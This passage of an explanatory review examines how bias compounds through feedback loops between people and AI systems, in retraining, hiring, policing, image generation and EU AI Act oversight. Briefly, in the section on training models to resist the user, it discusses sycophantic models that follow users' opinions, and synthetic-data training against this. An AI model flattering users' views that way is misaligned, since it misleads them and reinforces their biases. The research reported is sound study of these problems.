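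Political bias and declining text quality seem to be separate problems inside the model. Wang and colleagues examined 9,216 units and found 3,243 whose weights changed in step with bias and 1,033 whose weights changed in step with text quality. The two groups shared 389 units, close to the 364 expected by chance. A developer who prevents the text from degrading therefore can't assume that the bias is also under control.

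Newer work has moved from politics to gender. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions, then on biographies that it had written itself. They tested each version by giving it a real biography and two related jobs, such as nurse and physician. For each profession c, the gap is

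EO_c = (share of men's biographies matched to the right job) − (share of women's biographies matched to the right job).

The overall score averages the squared gaps, so a score of zero means the model is equally accurate for men and women in every profession. The original model scored 10.3, and training on human biographies raised this to 13.2. The researchers then ran the loop in four ways, combining two training methods with two writing methods. The model either continued training from its last version or restarted from an earlier one each time. It wrote biographies either by completing the first 30 tokens of a real one, so about half of the text was still human-written, or from a prompt with three real examples.

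| Training and writing method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, real openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued, real examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Restarted, real openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarted, real examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

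The gap was above its starting value in every round of every run, and it often followed stereotypes. For example, the model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors. But the gap grew unevenly. In one run it fell by 3 points and then rose by 4, so differences of that size between methods may be noise.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. This fits the first round, when the gender gap widened and scores on a general knowledge test hardly moved, but it fits the later rounds less well. In the run that continued training with real examples, the knowledge score fell from 42% to 25%, the score expected from guessing on a test with four options. The gender gap also shrank almost to its starting value in that run, perhaps because a model that is getting worse at recognising jobs has less scope to favour either sex.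 A falling bias score therefore doesn't always mean that a model has improved.

All these models are small or old, and the researchers fed them much more of their own output than a developer normally would. The results show that loops can increase bias under those conditions, and that human data can limit the increase. They don't show whether bias grows from one version of a commercial chatbot to the next, or how fast.

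### How bias grows when people learn from each other

The simple growth model above has one user and one model, but people also pass judgements to each other. Hardy, Thompson and colleagues studied this without AI in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*. They showed 2,400 people displays of 100 green and blue dots for one second each and paid them for correctly saying which colour was more common. Some participants also earned money for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered. This gave them a reason to hope for that colour but no financial reason to change their answers. Each group had eight participants. Some worked alone, and others saw how many people in the previous group had chosen each colour.

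The table shows how often they chose the favoured colour.

| | Worked alone | Saw earlier judgements |
|---|---|---|
| No colour bonus | 52.6% | 51.2% |
| Colour bonus | 56.2% | 61.8% |

Seeing other people's judgements raised the share by 5.6 points among people with a bonus and slightly lowered it among those without. The interaction is 61.8 − 56.2 − 51.2 + 52.6 = 7.0 points, but this is weaker evidence of compounding than its size suggests, because participants saw only the judgements of others in the same bonus condition. No neutral people saw biased judgements, and they might have moved just as far if they had. The experiment shows that a network of biased people is more biased than the same people working alone, which is a different comparison from the two-by-two test of a user and a model.

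Hardy and colleagues explain the increase with a formula for the log-odds of choosing green:

α(k − n/2) + γ + β.

Here k is the number of people, out of n in the previous group, who chose green. The weight α measures how much their choices matter, γ is the evidence in the dots, and β is the participant's own preference. People in the previous group had the same preference, which had already raised k. A participant who takes their answers at face value therefore counts that preference twice. She also counts the evidence twice, which is why networks made people more accurate as well as more biased. Among people with a bonus, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 64.6%. Cutting people off from each other would lose that gain in accuracy.

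The researchers therefore tried changing which judgements people saw. Their method, called resampling, gives each judgement a weight proportional to

p(x) / q(x),

where q(x) is the probability that this particular person would give answer x, given her estimated bias, and p(x) is the probability in the wider population. Suppose someone with a preference for green says "green" 80% of the time on a display that divides the population evenly. Her "green" answers get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and her "blue" answers get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Participants still see only judgements from their own network, but they are more likely to see the surprising ones.

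Hardy and colleagues tested resampling in two more experiments, with 2,464 and 960 people. In the second, people with stronger biases were more likely to have their judgements passed on, as can happen on social media.

| | Alone | Network | Network with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, favoured colour | 54.0% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Experiment 2, correct answers | 57.4% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
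| Experiment 3, favoured colour | 52.7% | 57.6% | 54.0% |
| Experiment 3, correct answers | – | 59.4% | 59.9% |

Resampling removed about three-quarters or more of the increase in bias in both experiments, with no significant loss of accuracy. A developer might use a similar method to choose which recorded decisions a model learns from. But Hardy and colleagues could estimate each person's bias from many judgements of the same displays. A recruiter's decisions about applicants who differ in dozens of ways would give a much less certain estimate. A prejudice that nearly everyone shares would also be present in the wider population used as the standard, so resampling might not correct it.

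### Unequal treatment without biased data

A loop can also create a bias that wasn't in the data or in anyone's mind at the start. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2021) proposed that sensible decisions by individuals can produce false beliefs about groups. *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske) developed the idea in a study of hiring. An employer learns how well people perform only if she hires them. If she has had good results with one group, hiring from another feels like a risk, so she may never find out that the others are just as good.

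A simplified case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose everyone has a 90% chance of doing a job well, and a manager starts hiring from a different group only after someone fails. On average, she will hire ten people from the same group before she switches. If the success rate were 50%, she would hire two.

In the main experiment, 1,310 participants included some who chose members of four invented groups, such as the Tufas and the Rekus, for 20 kinds of job, and earned a point for each success. All four groups were equally likely to succeed. Other participants watched a mayor make the choices at random. The researchers measured how evenly the groups shared the jobs with entropy, which is highest when every group gets an equal share:

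H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is group i's share. People who made their own choices had an entropy 0.476 lower than people who watched random ones, so they sorted the groups into different jobs. They also carried lessons from one job to similar ones. One participant gave mostly high-status, high-trust jobs to the Aimas and mostly low-status, low-trust jobs to the Rekus, and then described the Aimas as competent and trustworthy and the Rekus as neither. The same thing happened in simulations with a decision rule that had no prior preferences and no limits on memory.

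If the problem arises because people have something to lose by trying something new, reducing that loss should help. Bai and colleagues tested this with another 807 people. A bonus for more diverse hires raised entropy by 0.390, making success rarer for every group raised it by 0.402, and making some groups unavailable at random raised it by 0.319. Each increase equals most of the gap in the main experiment. Stereotypes also weakened, though less consistently. However, the participants were online workers, and a real employer who deliberately made success rarer would give up a lot for fairness.

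Language models can become biased in the same way. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, used a similar method from psychology and found that models developed new biases about invented groups that didn't differ. The models' allocations were less fair than human participants' allocations, and the paper reports that newer and larger models did worse. Such new biases are a problem for any plan that relies on removing bias from training data. A recruiter and a chatbot that both started out unbiased could still come to favor one kind of applicant if they learned only from the people they hired.

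### From feedback loops to real inequality

The evidence so far comes from retraining studies on computers and laboratory experiments with people. Retraining studies can run a loop for many rounds, but researchers decide what goes back into the model. The experiments record real judgements, but usually in a single session and with no real applicants. To learn whether loops deepen inequality, researchers need records of what happened to people outside the study.

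Feedback loops probably affected inequality even before computers were involved. Wyllie and colleagues describe the maps that the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a US government agency, drew up in the 1930s. The maps' ratings reflected discrimination against Black and Jewish neighbourhoods, and governments and banks probably used them to decide where to lend. Less lending meant fewer Black homeowners and more segregation, which could then make the ratings look correct. However, it is difficult to separate the maps' influence from that of the prejudice that already existed when officials drew them.

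Predictive policing is the best-known case that involves software. Police record crime mostly where they patrol, and a program that learns from those records may send them back to the same places. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but old records show 55 offences in one and 45 in the other. If the program sends every patrol to the district with more records, and they record another 100 offences there, that district's share of recorded crime rises from 55% to 77.5%. If the program instead divides patrols in proportion to the records, the share stays at 55%, so the false difference persists but doesn't grow. The two policies differ in the same way as a model that always picks the more likely label and one that samples labels according to their probabilities.

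Lum and Isaac's 2016 study ran a crime-prediction algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have concentrated police in areas that already had many recorded offences, although estimates from survey data suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. Ensign and colleagues then used a mathematical model to show how such predictions can move further from true crime rates when the resulting police records are fed back into the algorithm. Both studies give strong reason to think this loop can happen, but they were simulations, so neither measured whether or how much it changed real patrols or arrests.

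Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) found that Google image searches for "person" returned a larger share of men in countries with greater gender inequality. In separate experiments, people who saw more male-dominated results were more likely to think of men for unfamiliar jobs and to choose men for them. The study therefore provides evidence for two links in a possible loop, from society to search results and from search results to judgement.

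The link from society to search results is a correlation, so it can't show which came first. Countries where fewer women hold public positions may produce fewer photographs of women. Countries also differ in wealth, language and internet use. The experiments do show that search results influence people's choices, but those choices were hypothetical. Nobody has shown that such choices made a country less equal, and the effect of image search would be hard to detect beside the effects of childcare, schooling and law.

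The gap in evidence is even larger for generative AI. None of the retraining studies described here used data from a deployed chatbot, and none of the experiments tracked whether people's decisions affected the training of a later model. Asadchy and Schich's collection of real image prompts shows what users ask for, but not whether the resulting pictures changed a later model or anyone's prospects. The Kentucky court records that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc discuss cover real decisions, but they involve risk scores rather than generative AI and don't show what happened after the judge responded.

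Growing bias also wouldn't always deepen existing inequality. Most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women and applicants with Black-sounding names. A loop that strengthened those preferences would be unfair to other applicants, but it might narrow some existing gaps in employment. Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men, so a woman might be more likely to get an interview but still receive a lower offer. The effect on inequality would depend on which bias returned as data and how many employers acted on it.

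A large employer could test part of this by introducing a chatbot in randomly chosen offices a year before the others. Researchers could compare whom the two sets of offices interviewed, hired and promoted, and how much they paid. They could then train one screening model on decisions from the offices with the chatbot and another on decisions from those without it, and give both the same new applications. If the first model treated a group worse than the second did, that would be evidence that the chatbot's influence had reached the model through its training data. To see whether it had deepened inequality, the researchers would also need to follow the rejected applicants, because someone who quickly finds an equally good job loses much less than someone who stops applying.

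## What reduces the combined bias

Correcting one bias can leave the other unchanged. In Gaudeul and colleagues' hiring experiment, user bias and model bias added together, so even a perfectly fair model would not have removed the professionals' own preferences. Correcting one bias can also make decisions worse if the two had been cancelling out. If a chatbot favours women and the recruiters who use it favour men, removing the chatbot's preference leaves nothing to offset the recruiters' preference. The best test of a remedy is therefore its effect on the decisions people make with a model's help, but few studies measure this.

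### Coaching people as they write prompts

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coaching for Inclusiveness*, tested an image generator that comments on a prompt before creating the image. If someone asked for beautiful girls in a forest, it warned that the prompt defined female beauty by appearance and suggested "enchanting individuals in a forest." The researchers randomly assigned 344 people to use this generator, one that encouraged detailed prompts, or one with no coaching, and asked them to generate a picture of any character.

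According to Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026), people with the inclusive coach reported more awareness of algorithmic bias than people with no coach. They also felt more able to write effective prompts than people with the other kind of coach or none. But both kinds of coaching made the program more frustrating to use, and some people resented criticism such as the coach's objection to a request for a cute toad.

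All these gains are self-reported. The reported results include no change in the prompts or the pictures, and some participants complained that the program had warned them about bias but still drew a biased picture.

Coaching could replace the user's bias with the model's. The coach's suggestion, "individuals", removes the user's reference to girls but leaves the model to decide who appears in the forest. Seshadri and colleagues found that a prompt for an engineer that doesn't mention gender can produce men in nine of ten pictures.

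Some users also want a stereotype for a practical reason. *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that participants wanted the people in their pictures to "look" disabled, which sometimes led them to perpetuate stereotypes. The Penn State team suggests letting users switch the coach off. That would reduce the frustration, but the users who most need coaching may be the first to switch it off.

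### Training models to resist the user

Developers can also make the model less responsive to the user's bias. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, the source of the false sums described earlier, researchers trained models on examples in which the user's opinion was unrelated to the right answer. Afterwards, the models were less likely to follow users' opinions on new prompts.

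If this kind of training made a model ignore every opinion, the model would lose the help that users' correct opinions gave in Seo and colleagues' tests, and it would keep whatever bias it had before the user spoke. Developers also have a commercial reason to be cautious, because participants in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' study preferred the sycophantic model.

A model could instead present evidence against the user's view. Adas and colleagues found that most models will do this when asked, but someone who wants confirmation is unlikely to ask. A model could also give broad answers without being asked. Broad answers changed people's views of ageing in Leung and Urminsky's experiment, while answers that opposed the user's view had little effect in Sharma, Liao and Xiao's experiment. However, the two experiments covered different topics.

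### Debiased pictures

*Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* tested a remedy that requires no effort from the user. The researchers put 100 short prompts to three image generators. GPT-4o then checked the pictures against a list of possible stereotypes and rewrote the prompts to avoid them. For example, "a Bangladeshi person" became a confident, smartly dressed Bangladeshi person in a city. The score for each picture is

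SSI = (1/N) Σ xᵢ,

where N is the number of items on the list and xᵢ is 1 if the picture shows stereotype *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Rewriting lowered the average score from 0.36 to 0.14 for nationalities, from 0.35 to 0.11 for occupations and from 0.37 to 0.18 for adjectives such as "beautiful".

The score can fall a lot without any change in who appears. The list for occupations has nine items, including gender, clothing, background and props. A picture with stereotypes in those four scores 4/9, or 0.44. If the rewritten prompt removes all of them except the gender stereotype, the score drops to 1/9, or 0.11. The researchers saw this pattern in some of their pictures. All the dietitians still looked female, and the musician was still a Black man with a guitar, though he now played at a public concert. GPT-4o also scored the results of the prompts it had rewritten, which could have made the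 method look better than it is, but its labels matched the researchers' own in about 88% of the cases they checked.

Users showed no clear preference for the debiased pictures over the originals. Seventeen people in the United States each compared nine pairs of picture sets, without knowing that an AI had made them. They chose the debiased set 72 times and the original 66 times, and were undecided 15 times. Several said they valued diversity but still found the familiar version more fitting. One participant accepted the stereotyped pictures of a beautiful person at first, but preferred the varied set after seeing it.

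The main drawback of debiasing was a loss of detail. Pictures of people of different nationalities became more alike, and the debiased pictures of "a felon" no longer clearly showed one. Some of the preference for the originals may therefore reflect their accuracy rather than prejudice. The study didn't measure participants' prejudices, so it can't show whether the most biased users were the ones who rejected the debiased pictures.

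### Whether a fair model helps a biased user

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI*, studied this problem with a program that recommends subjects to study at university. It learned from 16,619 Facebook users, representing each person's interests as a list of numbers, p. To remove gender, the researchers calculated the direction from the average man to the average woman, v, scaled to length 1, and subtracted the part of each profile that lay along it:

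p′ = p − (p · v)v.

If a profile is (3, 4) and the gender direction is (1, 0), the new profile is (0, 4). It keeps the information about the person's interests except the part that lies along the gender direction.

The researchers randomly assigned most of their 202 students to this debiased version or to a gender-aware one, which learned only from people of the student's own gender. The gender-aware version recommended computer science and mechanical engineering only to men, while the debiased version recommended them to men and women at similar rates. Students said whether they would consider each of the three suggestions they got. A yes scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0.5 and a no scored 0. The debiased version averaged 0.279 and the gender-aware version 0.372.

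Wang and colleagues conclude that developers can't fully solve the problem without also addressing users' bias. Students were less willing to consider subjects they thought the other gender dominated (0.23) than subjects they associated with their own (0.364). Most of this gap came from men, who scored 0.467 for subjects they saw as male and 0.145 for those they saw as female. Women's answers barely differed between the two kinds of subject.

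This aversion explains only a small part of the debiased version's lower score. Subjects that students associated with the other gender made up 25% of its suggestions, compared with 15% for the gender-aware version. Students' acceptance of these subjects was about 0.12 lower than for others, so the extra 10 percentage points would lower the average by only about 0.012, while the actual gap was 0.093. The debiased version had also stopped favouring popular subjects, and students may have disliked the more obscure ones.

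Neither version gave good advice. The gender-aware version scored 0.0016 and the debiased version 0.0024 on a 0-to-1 measure of their top three suggestions. A random ordering of the 1,380 subjects would score about 0.0015 if each person had one right answer. A student who rejected these suggestions may have been showing good judgement.

In a follow-up survey, 20 of the students rated ways of making debiased advice more acceptable. An explanation of the system's fairness scored highest, at 4.2 out of 5, and success stories about people of the student's own gender scored near the bottom, at 3.3. One student objected that such stories make the underrepresented group look like an anomaly. The ratings are the students' guesses about what would persuade them, since nobody tested the explanations on actual choices.

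Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence that a fair model can help, though the fair version removed only a gender preference and not a national one. The professionals in this experiment were choosing other people, so their bias could limit someone else's options, whereas the students were choosing for themselves.

### Deciding first and reviewing overrides

An employer can ask recruiters to record their own choice before they see the model's, so that it can't anchor their first impression. On its own, this offers limited protection. Glickman and Sharot's participants answered first on every trial and still picked up the classifier's bias, and practising without the AI didn't protect Vicente and Matute's participants from its errors. Neither experiment compared answering first with seeing the advice first on the same kind of case, so the procedure may still reduce bias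 somewhat.

It also produces a record of what the recruiter would have done without the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations review decisions to override an AI for bias. Suppose a fair model recommends the man in 50 pairs of applicants and the woman in another 50. If a recruiter overrules ten of the recommendations for women and two of those for men, she chooses 58 men. The difference in override rates, 20% against 4%, gives the employer a reason to investigate.

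But reviewing only overrides misses bias that people accept. If a model recommends the man in 80 of 100 equally matched pairs and the recruiter always agrees, there are no overrides to review. An employer would therefore also need to review a sample of the decisions in which the recruiter followed the model's advice. Some overrides will also be justified, since a recruiter may know something that the model doesn't.

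The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. Training individual recruiters may therefore achieve little if their employer's priorities stay the same. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which might also address the interviewees' complaint that they never learn how their choices turn out.

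### The dispute over human oversight

Many organisations rely on a human reviewer to catch a model's bias. *Better together* defends human oversight as a deliberate political choice that people might make, partly for fairness, even if machines could do the job. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes how British child welfare experts corrected bad advice from an algorithm. It also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

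The largest field study on the subject supports oversight. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, over 27 months. For each vacancy, a program suggested 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters could check these suggestions or skip them, and then search the database themselves. They couldn't see candidates' names, photographs or gender. The researchers measured

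ratio = (share of women selected) / (share of men selected),

so 0.8 means that a woman in the database was 80% as likely as a man to be selected.

| Who selected the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Program alone, top suggestions | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the suggestions | 0.854 |
| – candidates they took from the suggestions | 0.791 |
| – candidates they found in later searches | 0.876 |

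Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of people and AI was "more than the sum of its parts", but the apparent benefit may come largely from the kinds of job involved. Recruiters chose which vacancies to check, partly according to the industry and how hard the job looked. The program's own top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710 for the vacancies they checked and 0.699 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 for the vacancies they skipped. This gap of about 0.03 between checked and skipped vacancies existed before any recruiter had acted, and it makes up most of the 0.041 difference between the two groups of recruiters.

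The evidence that recruiters corrected the program is stronger, because it compares choices for the same vacancies. The ratio rose from 0.710 for the program's top suggestions to 0.791 for the candidates that recruiters contacted from its list. Candidates were no less likely to respond positively when the selection was more balanced. However, hiding names and photographs gave recruiters less opportunity to act on their own gender bias, so the result supports oversight combined with hidden identities. Jobindex also doesn't know who eventually got the jobs.

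Critics of oversight argue that the reviewer adds a second bias, and Gaudeul and colleagues' results partly support them. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight* (2025) lists several mistaken assumptions, including that people and machines work better together and that the human operator actually has the authority to decide. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) uses a mathematical model to show that the fairness of machine-assisted decisions can't be judged from the machine's predictions alone, because it also depends on the person's beliefs, incentives and existing bias.

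The two sides are partly answering different questions. A reviewer who often ignores a biased model will usually make fairer decisions than the model alone, but she may still decide less fairly than she would have without it. Kaya and Bogers provide good evidence of the first effect, and Gaudeul and colleagues of the second.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include those intended for recruitment. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them. The article names automation bias as something these people must be able to stay aware of, but it doesn't mention selective adherence or the reviewer's own prejudice.

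Awareness may not be enough, since a plain warning didn't stop Gaudeul and colleagues' participants from following the discriminatory AI. It is also hard to tell when a reviewer has failed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, so a reviewer of job applications would have to consider EU discrimination law as well as the provider's statistical measure of fairness. Courts have mostly applied that law according to context, without a fixed numerical test, so a regulator may have no agreed unbiased decision to compare with the reviewer's.

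If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, Article 15 requires the provider to eliminate the risk of a feedback loop, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, or to reduce that risk as far as possible. This rule fits a screening tool that updates itself from recruiters' choices. It fits less well when a company trains a new tool on last year's decisions. Article 10 covers some of that case by requiring providers to check training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs affect its later inputs.

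None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment and education
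- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices

The amendments also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that the people who use these systems had sufficient AI literacy, but now they need only support its development.

A recruiter pasting applications into a general chatbot is a harder case. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended use, and the chatbot's developer may never have offered it for hiring. The employer may take on legal duties by using it that way, but the developer may not have built in the oversight that Article 14 describes.

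### Auditing the person and the model together

Kaya and Bogers recommend regular audits that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. For each applicant, an employer would record the recruiter's first judgement, the model's recommendation and the final decision. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply, with these invented results:

| Stage | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
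|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' first judgement | 200 | 180 | 0.90 |
| Model's recommendation | 200 | 140 | 0.70 |
| Final decision | 200 | 160 | 0.80 |

The first row shows that the model's advice also kept 20 women from getting an interview. An audit that compared only the last two rows would miss this and show only the recruiters correcting the model. US regulators use 0.80 as a rough threshold for acceptable ratios, so an audit of the final decisions alone might find no problem.

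The first judgements may already reflect months of exposure to the model. An employer could detect this by having some randomly chosen recruiters work without the model for the whole period. It could also measure recruiters' preferences beforehand to test for compounding. These measurements would also help with resampling, which requires an estimate of each person's bias.

Monitoring should also cover what happens after the decision, although employers rarely find out how rejected applicants would have performed. Employers could get some of this evidence by interviewing a small random sample of rejected applicants, though this would mean conducting more interviews.

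These audits need information that employers often try not to collect. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters couldn't take it into account, and Kaya and Bogers later had to infer it from first names. An employer can avoid this conflict by storing such data where auditors but not recruiters can see it. Article 4a of the EU AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process ethnicity and other especially sensitive data in exceptional cases, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

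Small employers would still have too few applicants to detect such a gap reliably. In the invented example, the final decisions favour men by 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3. With 100 men and 100 women, the margin would be about 11 points, so the employer would need to pool its records with those of other companies to tell a real 4-point gap from chance.
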